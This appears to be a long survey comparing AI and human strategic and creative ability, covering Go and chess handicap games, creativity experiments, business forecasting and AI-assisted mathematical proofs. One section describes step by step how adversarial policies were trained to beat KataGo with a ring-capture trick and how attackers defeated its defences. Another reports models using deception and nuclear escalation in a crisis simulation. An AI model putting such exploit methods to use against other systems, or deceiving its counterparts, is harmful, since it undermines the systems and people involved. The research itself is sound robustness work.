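People can lose to a superhuman chess engine even in slow games where they start with an extra rook. At a tournament in December 2025, Leela won 18 slow games at rook odds. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) gives each player an accuracy percentage by comparing their moves with Stockfish's judgement. Nobody beat Leela with an accuracy below 97%, and some players lost with 90% to 92%. Typically, Leela kept the position complicated and slowly reduced its disadvantage until its opponent made a serious mistake that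 made the game close, then lost through a few smaller ones.

A player with an extra rook should always win, so no strategy can overcome that handicap against an opponent who makes no mistakes. Leela's wins at rook odds therefore all depend on human error, and the handicap a program can give measures both how well it plans and how often people make mistakes under pressure.

### Go with two extra stones

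Go programs could beat professionals with a two-stone handicap within two years of AlphaGo's match against Lee Sedol. In January 2018, FineArt, a program made by the Chinese company Tencent, gave Ke Jie two stones and beat him in 77 moves. The International Go Federation's *Two stones! Fine Art defeated Ke Jie 9P* reports that FineArt won 30 of its 34 two-stone games against professionals that month.

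Professionals still won some of these games. *Li Qincheng beats FineArt taking 2 stones in TWT* (Uberdude, 2018) describes a top Chinese player's convincing win in a large, messy fight. In December 2019 Lee Sedol ended his career with three games against HanDol, a Korean program. He won the first with a two-stone handicap, lost the second with no handicap, and lost the third with two stones again (The Korea Times, 2021).

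The handicap has hardly changed since. In *Go Lives*, Lantz reports being told in an August 2026 interview that FineArt wins about 90% of its two-stone games against professionals, and slightly fewer against the strongest ones. The 2018 figure was almost the same. Both figures come from informal games, and the recent ones allow only a minute per move. Professionals have also improved over those eight years, so the program may have become stronger without winning more often. Still, if a machine's lead over people keeps growing, we should expect a larger change than this.

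In July 2026, Shin Jin-seo of South Korea, who is ranked first in the world, won a slower and more serious match against KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. He won 2–1 with a two-stone head start. Shin had five hours per game, then 30 seconds per move. KataGo was also handicapped on time, since it had only 20 seconds per move and could not calculate while Shin was thinking.

Shin changed his approach after losing the first game heavily. According to Yangcheng Evening News' *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), he chose an opening that settled a large part of the board early and left KataGo less room to catch up. He won by 4.5 points. Hong Kong Economic Journal's *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* (2026) reports that the third game had no fierce fighting in the middle and that Shin won it by 11.5 points.

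Two stones are worth about 17 to 18.5 points, or 5% of the 361 points on the board. KataGo therefore recovered about 13 points in the second game and six or seven in the third. These figures probably understate its lead, because a player who is ahead will often give up a few points for safety. Shin's method is the reverse of Leela's, because a stronger player with fewer resources needs a complicated game and the weaker player does best by keeping it simple.

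### A trick that beats a superhuman program

ZME Science's *AI humiliated the world's Go champions now humans are making a comeback* reports that Kellin Pelrine, an American amateur, beat KataGo in 14 games out of 15. He had no extra stones and used a trick that a computer had discovered. His wins came more than three years before Shin's, so PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* is wrong to call Shin the first person to defeat KataGo.

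Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, found a way to beat KataGo by training a program only to do that. The program played against a fixed copy of KataGo rather than against itself, so it didn't have to become good at Go in general. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, and so learned which positions KataGo misjudges.

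The attack works in stages:

1. The attacker builds a small group of stones and lets KataGo surround it.
2. KataGo's surrounding stones join into a ring.
3. The attacker surrounds the ring from outside.
4. KataGo treats the ring as safe until it is too late to save, and the attacker captures all of it.

The attacker won all 1,048 games against a version of KataGo that played without searching ahead. When KataGo examined 4,096 positions before each move, which made it far stronger than any person, the attacker still won 973 of 1,000 games. The trick also works against other programs, and Pelrine used it to beat Leela Zero, another strong Go program.

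The attacker won 973 of 1,000 games against KataGo, which beats professionals, but the attacker is bad at Go and human amateurs beat it easily. This breaks an assumption behind Elo ratings that a player who beats a strong opponent will also beat weaker ones. Based on those 973 wins, the Elo formula would put the attacker about 620 points above KataGo.

Self-play helps explain the blind spot. A program that practises against itself learns only about positions that its own copies reach, and good players rarely build large rings. Jane Street's *Updates and a New Run*, an earlier article about training KataGo, had already listed blind spots for unusual shapes as a weakness of Go programs. Winning nearly every game also does not show that a program is close to perfect. *Analysing KataGo* (2024) gives an example from the board game Awari. When researchers checked two top programs against perfect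 play, the programs had chosen a correct move only 82% and 87% of the time, although people had assumed they were almost perfect.

KataGo's developers responded by adding ring positions to its training. By May 2023 the original attacker won only 118 of 2,000 games against the new version without search, and none of 400 with search. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further against the new version, and it learned to win again. It still used a ring, but built it along the side of the board instead of in a corner.

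In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng and colleagues (2024) tested this defence and two others, and newly trained attackers beat all three. Scientific American describes the other two. In one, the researchers trained KataGo against an attacker, then trained a new attacker against the improved KataGo, and repeated this for nine rounds. The last attacker won 81% of its games. In the other, they built a new Go program around a vision transformer, a type of network that may be better than KataGo's at connecting distant parts of the board. An attacker beat that program 78% of the time.

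KataGo started supporting transformer networks in 2026 because they play better with the same amount of computation. The 78% result gives little reason to think this change will remove the blind spot.

A program can therefore be far better than people on average and still lose to a person who knows its worst positions. Its average results matter most when opponents play normally, but its worst case matters when an opponent has time to look for a weakness and can keep using it. This is a limit on superhuman strategy, but a machine found KataGo's weakness, by playing many practice games against a copy that could not adapt. Professionals had trained with KataGo for years without finding it.

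### What people have learned from the machines

The quality of professional Go players' moves changed little for decades, then rose clearly after AlphaGo. Minkyu Shin and colleagues (2023) reported this in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty*, after studying more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. For each position, they used a superhuman program to estimate the chance of winning after the professional's move and after the program's preferred move. The smaller the difference, the better they rated the professional's decision.

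The researchers also looked for novel moves, meaning those that led to sequences absent from earlier professional games. These moves became more common after AlphaGo and more closely associated with good decisions. Professionals were not just repeating a fixed set of machine openings, although they do copy a lot. Digital Watch's *How AI changed the way Go players think* reports that Shin Jin-seo's moves match the AI's first choice more than 37% of the time.

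This evidence has two weaknesses. The study has no comparison group of professionals without access to AI, so other changes in training could explain part of the improvement. It also used a program to score the moves, so players who learned to copy the program's choices would score higher even where those choices were wrong. KataGo's mistakes with rings of stones show that such errors exist, but the errors are probably too rare in professional games to explain the whole result.

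People can also learn ideas taken from inside a program. Schut and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, looked for patterns in AlphaZero's network that influenced its choice of plan in chess. They kept those that were unusual in human games and that another network could learn from examples. Four leading grandmasters then tried to solve positions based on these ideas, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and tried new positions of the same kind.

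All four grandmasters did better on the second set of positions. That is encouraging because they have so little left to learn from other people, but four is a very small sample. There was no comparison group, so some of the improvement may have come from practice with this kind of puzzle. The experiment also did not measure whether they won more games afterwards.

The best human Go players have improved far less than the machines. Live in the Future's *The World's Most AI-Like Go Player Just Beat AI*, an unsigned blog post, gives Shin Jin-seo a rating of 3697 and Lee Sedol a rating of about 3540 in 2016. The best human player's rating therefore rose by about 157 points in ten years. DeepMind's programs gained about 1,450 points in less than two years, between the version that beat Lee and AlphaGo Zero. The human and machine ratings may not be on exactly the same scale, but an error of a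 few hundred points would not change the conclusion. Even after beating AI, Shin said that people cannot do so without a handicap.

A likely reason is that people can learn a program's ideas but not its ability to calculate. Shin said after the match that copying AI moves had led him into heavy fighting and easy losses. The moves were good for a player who could work out the complications. He did better when he used what he knew to avoid positions where calculation mattered most.

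### What games leave out

Self-play depends on an exact simulation, which is rarely available outside games. A company with a new business plan may get one attempt and wait years for the outcome, and any simulation of its market will contain errors. KataGo developed a serious blind spot even though its simulator was perfect, so a system trained in a flawed one could have more.

Self-play also needs an undisputed winner, and even Go does not always have one. An earlier attack by Wang and colleagues tricked KataGo into passing, which ends the game, before removing some hopeless enemy stones. KataGo lost under the computer scoring rules the researchers used. Human players would normally agree that those stones were dead and give KataGo the win, so some critics did not count the attack as a victory at Go. Wang and colleagues fixed this weakness by hand. In business or politics, people often disagree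 about what counts as success, which makes it harder both to train a strategist and to tell whether it has surpassed people.

Because their rules are fixed, games can understate or overstate the advantage a better strategist would have elsewhere. Every chess game starts from the same position, so a program gets no extra pieces for having won earlier games. Outside games, a successful strategist can use its winnings to buy computers, hire people or gain influence, so a small lead in planning could grow into a large lead in resources. But its rivals, unlike chess players, can form alliances against it, change the rules or refuse to take part.

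## Experiments comparing AI and people on creativity and strategy

Outside games, researchers usually have to measure creative strategy indirectly. Some calculate how much a person's ideas differ from one another. Others ask judges to rate ideas without knowing who wrote them. A few have carried out the ideas to see whether they worked. The forecast requires plans that are effective as well as original, and only a real trial can settle whether a plan is effective.

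### How researchers score divergent thinking

Divergent thinking is the ability to come up with many different answers to an open-ended question. Psychologists often test it with the alternative uses task, in which people think of uses for a common object. Using a brick to build a house is ordinary, while using it as a paperweight is more original. Judges usually score the answers by hand, which is slow and subjective.

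The Divergent Association Task needs no judges. People list ten nouns that are as different from each other as possible, and a computer scores the first seven valid ones. It represents each word as an arrow in a space of many dimensions, based on which words appear together in a huge collection of text. Arrows for related words point in similar directions, so the cosine of the angle between them is close to 1. Seven words make 21 pairs, and the score is the average distance between them:

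score = (100 / 21) × Σ (1 − cos(wᵢ, wⱼ))

"Shoes" and "soccer" are close together, while "rosemary" and "prickle" are far apart. Most scores fall between 50 and 100. People who score well also tend to do well at the alternative uses task and some kinds of problem-solving.

That link was found in people and may not hold for machines. The test produces only a list of words, which can't be judged by whether it achieves a goal. *Beyond Divergent Creativity* (2026) also questions whether the test is a valid measure of creativity in language models, since it mainly captures novelty.

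### Average people and the most creative people

*Divergent creativity in humans and large language models* (Bellemare-Pepin, Lespinasse and colleagues, 2026) is the largest comparison, covering language models and 100,000 people from five English-speaking countries. The team, led by the neuroscientist Karim Jerbi, gave each model the word test 500 times. OpenAI's GPT-4 beat the human average and Google's Gemini Pro roughly matched it. The other models in the main comparison, including GPT-4 Turbo and Anthropic's Claude 3, scored lower.

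The team then added more models, released between January 2023 and June 2025. Several beat the average person, but none matched the average score of the more creative half of the sample. The top tenth of people were even further ahead. The newest models were already seven months old when the paper came out in January 2026, and they are now about a year and a half old.

With its randomness setting turned up, GPT-4 averaged 85.6, which was higher than 72% of the human scores. If human scores follow a bell curve, the average of the top half is at about the 79th percentile, only about 7 percentile points above GPT-4's average.

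The comparison also favours people because the researchers chose the top people by their scores on this same test, but averaged all of each model's attempts. People who do very well on one attempt have usually had some luck, and would probably score lower on a second. A fairer test would measure the top people again, or compare them with each model's best lists. Even then, the gap might not close, because the higher-scoring models' results varied less.

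Results were similar for longer texts. Human-written haiku and film synopses varied more in meaning than GPT-4's, although the human haiku came from a website for enthusiasts, who are probably better at writing haiku than most people.

Newer and larger models have not steadily widened their lead on these tests. GPT-4 Turbo did clearly worse than the older GPT-4. *Scaling Language Models Show Diminishing Returns in Divergent Creativity* (Zhuo, Tong and colleagues, 2026) tested 35 models with 14 million to 2.4 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Models ten times larger scored about 1.5 points higher on the word test, less than a quarter of the standard deviation among people, and the gain shrank with each further tenfold increase. The pattern was the same when the models wrote film plots.

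These results count against the idea that originality rises automatically with scale. They are weaker evidence about AI progress in general, because developers can improve a model in many ways without making it larger. The word test also has a practical maximum of about 110 points, so some slowing in gains is inevitable as scores approach it.

### Ideas that people judge

People can rate creative work for usefulness as well as novelty. For *Creative and Strategic Capabilities of Generative AI* (2024), Bohren, Hakimov and Lalive published their main hypotheses before collecting data. They gave US adults ten minutes and up to 1,000 characters either to invent something or to describe a future town or society. Participants whose texts ranked in the top tenth earned a £5 bonus. In May 2023 the researchers gave the same task to ChatGPT, running GPT-4, and to Google's chatbot Bard.

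More than 3,000 other people rated the texts from 0 to 10. ChatGPT's texts averaged 7.24, about 1.9 points above those by people working without AI, while Bard's averaged 0.9 points below those by the same people. About 43% of ChatGPT's texts ranked in the top tenth, compared with 4% of those by people working without AI. Of the 17 best texts, ChatGPT wrote eight, people working without AI wrote six, and people using AI wrote three.

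Bias against AI cannot explain this result, because it would lower ChatGPT's scores. Raters who knew that some texts came from AI gave lower scores to the texts they believed were AI-written, but they often guessed wrong. Length does not explain the result either, because ChatGPT's texts were shorter than people's.

Even the 86 participants who had access to GPT-4 did worse than ChatGPT alone, averaging 5.84. The chatbot apparently gave them worse answers than it gave the researchers. Bohren and colleagues suspect this was because they had told ChatGPT to be creative, while participants probably just pasted in the question.

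Instructions and model versions may also explain why experiments disagree. In an earlier study that used the same task, raters scored people's texts higher than the AI's, but the AI was the older GPT-3.5 and was simply asked to answer the question. A low score can therefore mean that the same model would have done better with different instructions.

By 2026, people's ratings favored AI's ideas by a larger margin. *Multi-agent AI systems outperform human teams in creativity* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 341 ideas from 114 human teams with 4,541 ideas from teams of AI agents. The agents ran on two OpenAI models from 2025, GPT-4.1 and o3. The six problems included plastic waste, staff leaving a company and a few deliberately odd scenarios. Five people rated every idea for novelty and usefulness without knowing its source, and each idea's creativity score was the product of the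 two ratings.

| | AI teams | Human teams |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 0.532 | 0.309 |
| Usefulness | 0.583 | 0.569 |
| Creativity, average idea | 0.297 | 0.151 |
| Creativity, average of the top 5% | 0.53 | 0.37 |
| Creativity, best single idea | 0.77 | 0.48 |

The average AI idea scored 1.5 standard deviations higher on creativity than the average human idea. If both sets of scores follow bell curves, that puts it above about 93% of the human ideas. Almost all of this lead comes from novelty, and the difference in usefulness was not statistically significant.

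AI also leads when the top 5% of ideas from each group are compared. This is fairer than comparing each group's best idea, since the AI teams had 13 times as many chances to produce a top idea. Discussion between agents helped, but a model working alone also beat the human teams by a wide margin.

This experiment and the word test, in which the top people beat every model, measure different things, so their results don't necessarily conflict. A person can be very good at finding unrelated words without being good at finding ways to reduce plastic waste. Neither experiment recruited people known for exceptional creative achievement, so "top people" means the best of the volunteers.

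Reviews of the wider research also reach different conclusions. According to PsyPost, de Rooij and Biskjaer pooled earlier comparisons and found no consistent advantage for AI or people, and the large differences came from a few studies. *Evaluation of Large Language Models as Tools, Models, and Partners* (Huang, Liu and Yang, 2026) finds that AI beats the average person in most independent comparisons, by 0.5 to 2.6 standard deviations.

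Part of that range comes from how many ideas each side may submit. A model can produce dozens of answers in seconds, and the best of dozens will usually beat the best of five. When experimenters limited the AI in advance to the same number of answers as people, its advantage in originality was moderate. That limit is fair for comparing the quality of individual ideas, but a company that wants one good plan would let the machine produce thousands.

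Huang and colleagues also describe an experiment with ambiguous pictures in which AI's interpretations were more varied on average, but the best human interpretations beat the best AI ones. AI's lead is clearest in short verbal tasks.

### One good idea or a hundred different ones

Producing thousands of ideas is useful only if they differ. In Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues' experiment, 70% of GPT-4's word lists included "microscope" and 60% included "elephant". More than 90% of GPT-4 Turbo's lists included "ocean". People's most common choice, "car", appeared in 1.4% of their lists. Brian Uzzi, a professor at Northwestern University, found that chatbots mostly draw on about 850 words for this test, according to Kellogg Insight's *When It Comes to Creativity, AI Doesn't Always Have the Answer* (2026).

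Bohren and colleagues also found less variety in ChatGPT's best texts than in the best human texts. They grouped texts with similar meanings and counted each group as one idea. The 100 highest-rated human texts contained 52 distinct ideas, and ChatGPT's best 100 contained 36. These numbers depend on how similar two texts must be to count as the same idea, which the researchers admit is somewhat arbitrary. With a looser definition, the human texts contained ten ideas and ChatGPT's contained seven.

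Cambridge Judge Business School describes another experiment, which compared groups of people with repeated answers from one model on 13 creative tasks to estimate how many people the model could replace. Ten answers from the model were collectively as creative as those of eight to ten people. Beyond that, matching each extra person took two more answers from the model.

*Scientists tested the creativity of AI models* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study by Emily Wenger and Yoed Kenett in which chatbots matched or exceeded people on individual tasks but gave answers very similar to each other's. Using several different models therefore adds less variety than one might expect. This is a particular weakness in strategy, because a plan is unlikely to surprise competitors who have received much the same one.

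People who work with AI can pick up this sameness. Clin Lai, Roger Beaty and colleagues compared 68 pairs of people with 72 people who each worked with a chatbot, taking turns to suggest uses for objects and to write stories. In an interview with McAuliffe (2026) in *Q&A*, Lai and Beaty say that the human pairs produced about 10 uses per object and the people with AI about 12. The chatbot's ideas were four times as long, and the people with AI seemed more original until the researchers accounted for length. The human pairs' ideas were more varied, and the difference grew as the work went on.

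AI never worked alone in this experiment, though news reports sometimes describe it as a contest between people and AI. The researchers suspect that participants put in less effort when they had a chatbot partner. The result is therefore compatible with the strong performance of AI teams in Hu and colleagues' experiment.

AI does not always make groups less varied. In *Human-AI Synergy Supports Collective Creative Search* (2026), groups that mixed people and AI did better than groups of either alone, and their guesses stayed diverse. Uzzi's students also did better when they asked the chatbot how to approach the word test than when they asked it for words. The chatbot suggested choosing ten broad categories first and then one word from each.

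### Playing against an opponent

A strategist also has to respond to what other people do. Bohren and colleagues tested this in people and ChatGPT with 24 rounds of rock-paper-scissors. Some players faced an opponent who chose all three moves equally often, while others faced one who never played scissors. The opponent's moves were fixed in advance, and the experimenters told the players so.

Paper always wins or draws against an opponent who never plays scissors. A win scored one point and a draw half a point, so a player who always chose paper would expect nine points from the last 12 rounds, and one who chose at random would expect six. People averaged about 6.8 and ChatGPT 6.3. Both had learned to play rock less often, but people played paper nearly six times in those 12 rounds and ChatGPT just over four.

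People outscored ChatGPT in this comparison, but neither played well. People gained only about a quarter of the points available above random play, and ChatGPT gained a tenth. The model dates from 2023, before developers trained models to reason at length, so the experiment is weak evidence about current ones. It also tested spotting a missing move, which is a small part of strategy.

The board game Diplomacy is a much richer test because its seven players negotiate in private, make and break alliances, and then all move at once. *Human-Level Play in the Game of Diplomacy* (2022) describes Cicero, a program from Meta that combined a language model with a planning system. Cicero played 40 games against people in an online league, scored more than twice the average, and ranked in the top 10% of those who had played more than one game. This is probably the best evidence of machine strategy that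 depends on persuading people. But the program was built for one game with fixed rules, and the league was not a world championship.

Simulated crises have no agreed winner, so they show more about how AI behaves than about how well it plays. In *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Lamparth and colleagues gave the same fictional crisis between the United States and China to 214 national security experts and to simulated teams run by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The experts and the models made broadly similar choices but differed on many individual actions, and the models could be more aggressive. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne had newer models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. The models reasoned about each other's intentions and used deception, and at least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in 95% of the 21 games. No people played, so the experiment cannot show whether the models'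 strategy was better than a human leader's.

Negotiation research has the same gap. In *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro and colleagues (2025) ran a competition in which people wrote instructions for AI negotiators, which then bargained with each other more than 100,000 times. Warm, friendly agents did better overall, and dominant ones were good at claiming a larger share of a deal. These results show which instructions work against other AI agents, but not whether the best agents would beat a skilled human negotiator.

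### Business plans and bets on new ventures

Business strategy is closer to what most forecasters have in mind. *Artificial Intelligence and Strategic Decision-Making* (Csaszar, Ketkar and Kim, 2024) used data from a leading startup accelerator and a startup competition to compare AI-written business plans with entrepreneurs' own, and AI's evaluations of plans with investors'. The AI did about as well as the people at both tasks. Investors are better judges of a business plan than random volunteers, but they are judging a document, and many plans that investors like go on to fail.

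A later experiment checked AI's judgement against real outcomes. Csaszar and colleagues (2026), in *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, chose 30 technology projects that were still raising money on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter. All had launched after the models' training data ended, so no model could have known the results. The models compared every pair of projects in both orders, making 870 comparisons, and the researchers used these choices to rank the projects.

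The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, ranked nearly four out of five pairs of projects in the right order. Its ranking had a correlation of 0.74 with the money the projects eventually raised, where 1 would be a perfect match. The human judges were 346 experienced managers and three investors with business degrees, and their correlations ranged from 0.04 to 0.45. Combining people's judgements with the AI's did not beat the best model alone.

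This is stronger evidence than any rating of ideas, because the outcome was real and nobody knew it beforehand. But it covers only one part of strategy, since the models chose among plans that people had already made rather than inventing one. Thirty projects is also a small sample, and raising money from the public is an early step that does not guarantee a successful business.

When business owners act on AI's advice, the results are less impressive. In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (2023), Otis and colleagues gave randomly selected Kenyan entrepreneurs access to a GPT-4 adviser. It had no clear effect on average. Businesses already doing well improved, while struggling ones did worse. The advice may have been sound in both groups, but its value depended on which problems the owners asked about and what they did with the answers.

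People also have to follow a strategy for it to work. In *AI as strategist*, the economist Joshua Gans examines this problem with a theoretical model. A leader's plan creates value by picking good options and by getting everyone to act consistently. AI can investigate options cheaply and may predict their results more accurately when there is plenty of data. But if employees don't believe in its plan, the company loses the benefit of coordination unless the AI has formal authority. Gans expects people to keep an advantage in decisions about brands, new markets and research, where there is little evidence and agreement depends on shared experience. This advantage is an assumption of his model that no experiment has tested.

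### Research ideas before and after testing

Two linked experiments on research ideas give the clearest evidence of the difference between how original an idea is judged to be and how well it proves to work. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), Si, Yang and Hashimoto recruited 49 specialists in language technology to write one research proposal each. An AI system based on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote proposals on the same topics. The researchers put all the proposals into the same format and style, and 79 specialists reviewed them without knowing which were the AI's.

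The reviewers rated the AI's ideas as more novel than the human ones (5.64 versus 4.84 on a ten-point scale) and slightly less feasible. Most of the people had thought of their idea on the spot, so they may not have submitted their best work. Only around 200 of the about 4,000 ideas the AI generated on each topic were distinct.

In *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), Si, Hashimoto and Yang then randomly assigned 43 specialists to carry out either an AI idea or a human one. Each spent more than 100 hours on the project and wrote a short paper, which other specialists reviewed blind. Both groups of ideas scored lower than they had before being carried out, but the AI ideas' scores fell significantly more on every measure, including novelty, excitement and effectiveness. The AI's lead disappeared, and on many measures the human ideas now scored higher.

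A likely reason is that a reviewer can see at once that an idea is unusual, but somebody has to do the work to find out whether it needs an unrealistic amount of computing or whether a simpler method works just as well. The AI ideas for plastic waste and staff turnover that Hu and colleagues' judges rated as novel and useful could have similar problems, since nobody has tried them.

The result also rests on only 43 projects and on reviewers' judgments of the finished papers. A longer project might reveal strengths that a three-month one cannot. The AI is also more than two years old. Newer models can run many experiments themselves, so they could submit only ideas that have passed a first test.

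Skill at generating research ideas also seems partly separate from general ability. Huang and colleagues describe LiveIdeaBench, a test in which more than 40 models proposed scientific ideas from a single keyword and other models rated them. General intelligence scores predicted the results poorly. One small model, QwQ-32B-preview, did about as well as leading models that were far more capable overall. This weakens the forecast's link between creative strategy and general ability, at least for untested ideas.

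### Which parts of creative strategy AI has won

The experiments give different answers for different parts of creative strategy, and they used models of very different ages.

| Part of creative strategy | People compared | Best or newest AI tested | Who did better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listing unrelated words | 100,000 adults | Models up to June 2025 | AI against the average person, people in the top half |
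| Proposing ideas that judges find new and useful | Teams of three or six | GPT-4.1 and o3 (2025) | AI, including among the best ideas |
| Keeping a set of good ideas varied | US adults | GPT-4 (2023) | People |
| Exploiting an opponent's habit | US adults | GPT-4 (2023) | People, narrowly |
| Negotiating and planning in Diplomacy | Online league players | Cicero (2022) | AI against most players |
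| Picking projects that will raise money | Managers and three investors | Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) | AI |
| Proposing research that works when tried | Specialists | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) | Neither clearly |

The age of the models matters more for some results than for others. If a model from 2025 beat people, a better one from late 2026 probably would too, although GPT-4 Turbo's drop on the word test shows that a newer model can be worse at a particular task. A model's loss to people in 2023 is much less informative, because newer models may not have the same weakness. The experiments are therefore more likely to understate what AI can do now than to overstate it.

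These experiments do not establish that AI has surpassed people at creative strategy, which is the forecast's starting condition. AI has passed ordinary people at proposing ideas that seem creative, and in one experiment it was better at identifying which of other people's ideas would succeed. No experiment here has compared the results when a current model and the best human strategists, with equal resources, devised and carried out original plans for the same open-ended problem. In business or diplomacy that could take years, and the model would be obsolete by then. Mathematics avoids the delay because a proof can be original and anyone with the right software can check it.

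## AI against experts on real problems

Mathematicians often judge each other by the hardest problem they have solved, and by that measure AI advanced very quickly in 2026. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that a language model first resolved a somewhat famous problem in May, when OpenAI announced a result on the Erdős unit distance conjecture. In September OpenAI solved a much more prestigious problem on the Navier-Stokes equations of fluid flow, and in October it released hundreds more results. On November 20 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics. He found the proof with Anthropic's model Claude.

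Only three months earlier, Claude had tried to prove the hypothesis and failed. The attempt produced a new result on a related problem, which Anthropic published. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* concluded in August that the hypothesis was no closer to a solution.

### How the Riemann proof works

Prime numbers become rarer as numbers get larger, and mathematicians can predict how common they should be on average. The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, is that the actual distribution never differs too much from this prediction (Yates, 2026, *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*).

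The exact version concerns the zeta function, which takes complex numbers as inputs. Each important zero, an input where the function equals zero, adds a wave to the error in the predicted number of primes up to x. If the zero has real part β, its wave grows roughly like x^β. The hypothesis is that β = 1/2 for all of these zeros. For primes up to a trillion, this would keep the error on the order of a million, while a zero at β = 3/4 could allow errors nearer a billion.

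Mathematicians had long ago proved a similar statement in a simpler setting, where polynomials replace whole numbers. One proof, by Sergei Stepanov, limits the number of solutions to an equation by building a polynomial that has a repeated zero at each solution. A polynomial of degree 1,000 has at most 1,000 zeros, counting repeats, so if each solution accounts for ten of them, there can be at most 100 solutions. But mathematicians find repeated zeros by differentiating, and whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of a derivative.

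The new proof replaces the repeats with theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. It chains together about √x lifts, one for each repeat. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes extensively from the announcement, in which Alpöge credits Claude with suggesting the chain's length and says it will astonish other mathematicians.

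Liu (2026), in *On a complete written proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, sets out the argument in about 700 pages. It centers on a determinant, a number that measures the volume spanned by a large family of functions. Much simplified, the proof shows that this number lies between two limits:

A − E ≤ log(determinant) ≤ A − m × R + E

Here R is the relative excess of primes over the prediction, m is the number of theta lifts in the chain, A is a term that appears in both limits, and E stands for the errors. Each lift lowers the upper limit by R. If R were too large, the upper limit would fall below the lower one, which is impossible, so R can be at most 2E/m. Since m is about √x and E grows much more slowly, the excess stays within the range the hypothesis allows.

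A zero with a real part above 1/2 would eventually produce an excess larger than the limit allows, so no such zero exists. A symmetry of the zeta function then rules out zeros below 1/2. Mathematicians already understood these last steps, and *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) explains that the difficulty was in proving the limit on the excess.

In March the mathematician Terence Tao had said a problem like this would probably need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas. Mathematicians have so far found no new type of mathematics in the proof, but it connects many areas. Zador's *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof* sorted the steps of five computer-checked proofs into 35 fields. The Riemann proof covered the equivalent of 12 fields, and 29% of the links between its steps joined different fields. Both figures were higher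 than for the other four proofs, three of which came from people. Five proofs are a small sample, and the method was crude, since a program assigned fields from the names of files and results.

Zador compares Claude's approach to Deep Blue's brute-force search in chess. The comparison fits the proof's breadth better than its strategy, because Alpöge and Claude followed an analogy with one older proof. In Boden's terms, their work is combination on a very large scale. It is strong evidence that AI can help find original plans that work, but not that AI can create a new space of ideas.

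### What people contributed to the Riemann proof

Alpöge chose the direction. He thought of combining two very different lines of argument that had worked together in a simplified problem, and he found the setting for trying them on the real problem. Claude then supplied much of the technical work and many of the new ideas. Alpöge writes that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". His timeline runs from October 6, when OpenAI announced a result he built on, to November 16.

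The proof came as 17 million lines of code in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every logical step. Volunteers checked it within a day. The Lean community's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists four things they confirmed:

- Experts had vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis, which was already in Lean's mathematical library.
- The code compiles without errors.
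- It proves that exact statement and not a similar one.
- Several independent checking programs accept the proof, so it does not depend on a bug in one of them.

People also did most of the work to make the proof usable, often with AI's help. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that Luke Sernau, working with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, rewrote it in about 76,000 lines. They posted this version five days after the original, which was more than 200 times longer. Liu used both Claude and OpenAI's Codex for drafting, reasoning and checking.

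The nearest human comparison is a 940-page draft proof by Alessandro Masullo, who had worked on it without AI for more than a decade. A colleague announced it within hours of Alpöge's. Masullo said it was far from ready, and readers using AI models found problems in it within hours (Torres, 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*).

An expert working with AI finished in about six weeks what nobody had managed in 167 years. This shows a very large lead over people without AI, but it does not show what Claude could have done alone. Claude's failure in August might suggest that expert guidance was essential, but the model may also have improved since then. Torres cites Quanta Magazine's contrast between Alpöge's long collaboration with Claude and OpenAI's October results, most of which came from a single prompt. AI can now produce significant mathematics with little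 guidance, although the hardest result so far came with extensive guidance.

### Two long-standing assumptions about hard problems

In theoretical computer science, researchers measure progress by how the number of steps grows with the size of a problem. The 3SUM problem is to decide whether any three numbers in a list of n add up to zero, and the standard method takes about n² steps. The all-pairs shortest paths problem is to find the shortest route between every two points in a network of n points, and the standard method takes about n³ steps. For decades nobody lowered either exponent. Researchers came to assume that nobody could, and used these two assumptions to argue that many other problems were also hard.

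*Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) refuted the 3SUM and APSP hypotheses in October, with running-time exponents of 1.9992 for 3SUM and 2.9995 for APSP. Claude discovered the algorithm.

Earlier work had shown that both problems come down to the same task of multiplying a table of N rows and D columns by a table of D rows and N columns, but reporting only some of the N² entries in the result. There were two obvious ways to get N²/√D of those entries. Calculating each one separately takes about N²√D steps. Calculating the whole table by a fast method takes about N² steps, but most of the results aren't needed.

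Claude's algorithm starts from a fast method, published by Don Coppersmith in 1982, that repeatedly splits a large multiplication into smaller ones. The splits form a tree, with the actual multiplications at the tips of the branches. Claude's algorithm follows a branch only if it leads to a wanted entry, and takes about N²/D^0.063 steps, fewer than the number of entries in the full table.

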